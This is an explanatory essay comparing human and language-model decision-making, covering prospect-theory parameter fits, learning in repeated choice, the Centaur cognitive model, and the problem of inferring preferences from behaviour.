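Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for these conclusions. Ge and colleagues modelled the pairs on classic problems in which people depart from the highest average payoff, which they think probably explains the figure of 0.14. Choosing a lower average payoff is not in itself a mistake. Someone who takes the certain 3,500 can satisfy every axiom of expected utility, as long as the first 3,500 matters more than four times as much to her as the next 1,500.

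### What the fitted numbers mean

Ge and colleagues then fitted a version of prospect theory to each language model, and to the people as a single group. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the equations are

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and −(−x)^σ for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

u = w(p) · v(x)

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (u(A) − u(B))))

The parameter σ controls how quickly value grows with money, and a σ below 1 makes a chooser cautious about gains. A γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The last parameter, β, measures decisiveness. A chooser with a β near 0 picks at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the option with the higher u. Gains and losses have separate βs. A payoff maximiser has σ and γ at 1 and both βs at 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed.

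| Stated probabilities | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ge and colleagues read these figures as evidence that people and most of the language models have similar attitudes to risk and probability, and differ mainly in decisiveness. The second pair of gambles shows why such summaries can mislead.

 

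With 5,000 scaled to 1, the gamble is worth 0.727 and the certain payment 0.733 under people's figures, so the equation predicts that 36 percent will gamble. Under GPT-5.1's figures, the gamble is worth 0.737 and the predicted rate of gambling is 97 percent. The two have the same σ, and a difference of only 0.02 in γ reverses which option is worth more. If people kept their own γ but became as decisive as GPT-5.1, they would almost never gamble.

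Very different parameter values can also produce the same choices. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's σ describes a chooser who is cautious about gains, and Olmo-3-7B-Think's describes one who is drawn to risk. Yet both models' values predict choosing the option with the higher average payoff in all three pairs, as setting σ and γ to 1 would. Distinguishing these descriptions would require new gambles, because asking about the same pairs in hundreds of ways can't do it.

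A more familiar version of the equation has a single β and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion parameter, λ. When Ge and colleagues used it, the fit was about as good, but people's σ fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and their γ from 0.79 to 0.13. For gambles that involve only gains or only losses, the two versions are equivalent, with the β for losses equal to λ times the β for gains. But the researchers kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000, and people's β values of 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses would require a λ of about 0.0001. The limit on λ probably distorted σ and γ. Gambles that mix gains with losses would help to separate λ from β.

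Even β has a different meaning for people and for language models. If half of the 360 people always chose A and the other half always chose B, the group's β would be close to zero, though no one was undecided. A language model's β comes from repeated answers by the same model.

The parameters also differed between the two formats. When people saw past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, their choices moved towards the payoff maximiser's, while the language models' choices moved away from them. GPT-4.1's σ rose from 0.79 to 1.53, so the model looks cautious with stated probabilities and risk-seeking with past payoffs. A σ estimated from the first format would have predicted its choices in the second badly.

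### Similar choices, different learning

An equation meant to fit both people and machines has more chances to fail when they choose over many rounds. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people and two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. In one task, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points a round. After each round, the chooser saw the results of both options.

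People chose B 71 percent of the time, and the language models chose it 74 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. Both groups seem to give the rare loss too little weight. But a rule of choosing whichever option paid more in the last round also picks B about 90 percent of the time, because B usually pays more. That rule matched 81 to 98 percent of the language models' choices in this task and only 67 percent of people's.

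The difference is clearest just after a loss. The language models nearly always avoided B in the next round and had mostly returned to it by the round after. People were least sensitive to the loss three rounds later, then gradually became more wary again. Unlike the language models, they also reacted to surprises. After choosing A and seeing B lose 10 points, people chose B next 58 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent after seeing B gain a point. An equation fitted only to the overall rates would not capture these patterns.

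In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted the same learning equation to people and to five language models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost points in the long run. All five models scored higher than people. According to their fitted parameters, they also learned faster, were more sensitive to outcomes and chose more consistently.

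In another task, players bet on whether a coin was under a red or a blue box. People staked about a quarter of their points when the odds were 6 to 4, and more as the odds improved. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 percent whatever the odds, which is consistent with maximizing only the average score.

Li and colleagues conclude that the underlying processes are fundamentally different. Their parameters alone can't establish that, because a common description can use one equation with different parameters for people and machines. Horowitz and Plonsky's evidence is stronger because the order of people's choices shows patterns that are entirely absent from the language models' choices.

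### Training towards and away from human behaviour

Post-training may account for part of the gap. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychological experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability language models assigned to each response, and compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models.

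The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But for instruction-trained models in the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Part of the reason may be that post-trained models give more predictable answers, while human behaviour varies. Binz and colleagues found that this was not the whole explanation, because the post-trained models were also worse at picking the response that people gave.

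Predicting a person's choice is different from making one's own. When a base model continues the transcript of an experiment, it predicts what the participant did next. Accurate predictions show that the model has learned regularities in human behaviour, but it may not choose the same way when acting for a user.

Further training can also improve a model's predictions of human behaviour. In 2025, Binz and other colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*, a model they made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, an earlier collection of experiments with about 60,000 participants. In the 2026 study, this extra training improved Centaur's predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data.

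*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes Centaur's results on the two-step task, in which a player's first choice affects which second choice they get. Some people plan through both steps, while others mostly repeat whichever choice was last rewarded. When Centaur made its own choices, it reproduced this spread of strategies. When it predicted people's actual choices, its average log loss was 0.51, equivalent to giving each choice a probability of about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two options.

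Critics suspect that Centaur may take a shortcut. If someone has pressed the left button in nine of the last ten rounds, a system can predict her next press without understanding the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) expresses the strongest version of this objection as

Cₜ₊₁ ⊥ {I, S, F} | C₁:ₜ

C₁:ₜ is the person's choices so far, Cₜ₊₁ is her next choice, I is the instructions, S is the stimuli and F is the feedback. The formula means that once we know her past choices, the instructions, stimuli and feedback don't help us predict the next one. Researchers can test this by removing the instructions, masking the content of the stimuli or leaving only the past choices, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Success on new tasks isn't enough to answer the objection, because a transcript of a new task still contains the person's earlier choices.

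*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could learn almost any data with statistical regularities. The paper is right about mechanism, and its objection recalls the earlier worry about theories that fit everything. But a flexible predictor is still a useful benchmark, because if Centaur predicts a set of choices much better than a four-parameter equation does, those choices contain a pattern that the equation doesn't capture.

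### Programs that reproduce mistakes

An alternative is to look for an explicit rule behind each answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, did this for wrong answers to ARC puzzles, the coloured-grid problems that Wang used to study persistence. They started with a short program that solves a puzzle and asked a language model to propose small edits that might produce a particular wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer exactly.

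In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. This simpler rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

The method reproduced 49 percent of the human errors analysed, and between 51 and 63 percent of the errors made by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b. For both people and machines, the programs tended to be simpler than the correct rule and sometimes fitted only some of the examples. The most common error for both was relying on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b's errors came from less simplified rules. LeGris and colleagues see a resemblance to Simon's satisficing.

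People and machines differed more in the kinds of errors they made and in which puzzles they found hard. Extra arithmetic appeared in about 5 percent of human errors and 10 to 16 percent of machine errors, while people more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring. The correlation between human and machine success rates across puzzles was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the machines.

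These programs are more informative than a value of σ because each one predicts what the solver would do with a new grid. But a typical human error matched two different programs, so even an exact match with behaviour can leave more than one explanation. The method also does not show how anyone arrived at a rule.

### One choice, three explanations

The problem is worse when the explanation has to separate what a chooser wants from how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a chooser by a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every situation. An explanation fits if

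p(R) = π

Suppose a woman chooses a job nearer home over a better-paid one. Let R equal 1 for the nearer job and 0 for the other.

| Explanation | Nearer job | Better-paid job | How she chooses | Her choice was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of R | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | The best available |
| Minimiser of −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | The worst available |
| Fixed habit | Any score | Any score | Takes the nearer job regardless | Good or bad, depending on the scores |

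An adviser who accepts the first explanation should help her get the nearer job, and one who accepts the second should try to stop her. Watching her make more choices won't show which explanation is right. One can extend R to give 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, much like the utility function of the twitching creature. All three explanations then fit every choice she ever makes.

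A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate her policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible.
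3. A sensible explanation has to specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are. This probably makes it longer.
4. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward function would give an equally good fit with hardly any more code.

The third step is a conjecture. The support offered for it is that a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The fourth step does not need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an adviser can't use simplicity to decide whether to help the woman or stop her.

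People still judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these from observing behaviour alone. The researchers who ran the planning experiments with the spider's web made one such assumption, that participants wanted points.

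With enough such assumptions, inference can work well. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated an agent that had to remember an object and then walk to the matching end of a maze. From fewer than 100 steps, their method recovered how quickly the agent's memory faded. But they gave the method the maze's layout, the agent's goal and the general form of its forgetting. If the goal were unknown, a wrong turn could equally indicate poor memory or a preference for the other end.

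### The inner rational agent

Economists face the same problem when they try to work out what is good for someone whose choices are inconsistent. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Two explanations fit these data. The true value could be $3.12, with sellers exaggerating losses, or it could be $7.12, with choosers underrating what they don't yet own.

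Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to recover the preferences underneath. They argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would benefit his health. But this knowledge may not determine how he should weigh pleasure against health. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning when he takes whichever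 is at the front, so removing Joe's errors need not reveal a stable preference.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, he presumably prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted being unable to buy it. If we asked him which regret reflects his true self, his answer would also depend on the context.

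*The econ within or the econ above* offers a better reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. We can then define her purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent, without assuming that she has an inner rational agent.

This removes the doubtful psychology but not the ambiguity. Joe would be consistent if he always took fruit or if he always took cake, and Savage could have restored consistency by changing either of his two answers. The same caution applies to machines. Wasson and colleagues obtained moral rankings by averaging a language model's answers. These rankings summarise the answers, but they are not evidence that the model contains a ranking that the prompts distorted.

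### Evidence beyond the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns evidence from behaviour alone, but researchers can often get other evidence too. This additional evidence differs between people and machines, and researchers must make a separate assumption to use each kind.

| Evidence | What it can help to show | What the modeller still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A person's response times | Whether two options were nearly tied | Slow choices are close ones, and the person wasn't just tired or careful |
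| A person's own account | Which features mattered to her | She reports the causes, and not merely plausible reasons |
| A machine's internal scores | How strongly it favoured an option | The scores reflect the option's value |
| A machine's training records | Which behaviour developers rewarded | The finished network pursues what they rewarded |
| Repeated runs of a machine | How much its choices vary by chance or with wording | All the runs belong to one chooser |

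Internal scores look like the most direct evidence. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investments by writing a single letter. Before it writes anything, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. The probability of writing "A" instead of "B" depends on the gap between their scores:

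P(A) / P(B) = e^((score of A − score of B) / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. With τ at 1, a gap of 2 makes A about seven times as likely as B. Economists use the same equation for people, but they have to infer the gap from many choices, whereas a researcher with access to an open model can read it directly after one question.

To interpret the gap as a difference in utility, Buchanan and Foster assume that the scale linking scores to utility stays the same across prompts. To estimate risk aversion, they also assume a particular formula for how an investment's utility depends on its return and risk. Some of their results cast doubt on the first assumption, since moving an option to another position could change its score. The method also covers only immediate one-token answers, so it doesn't measure a preference that a model reaches after a long trace.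 And a high score for A could come from a fixed habit of writing "A" rather than a preference for the investment.

Machines are also useful to study because researchers can install a preference in them and then check whether their methods detect it. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices matched those targets closely. Economists can't test their estimates this way on people, because nobody can give a person a known utility function. However, the check depends on the installed preference working the same way as those a model acquires in ordinary training.

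Researchers might also be able to tell a habit from a calculation by looking inside a network, if they could see whether it compares the options. They could not tell a maximiser of R from a minimiser of −R this way, because taking the highest of a set of numbers is the same operation as taking the lowest of their negatives. Training records at least show which behaviour a machine's developers meant to encourage. The nearest equivalent for people is natural selection, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's goals are not the same as what evolution selected for.
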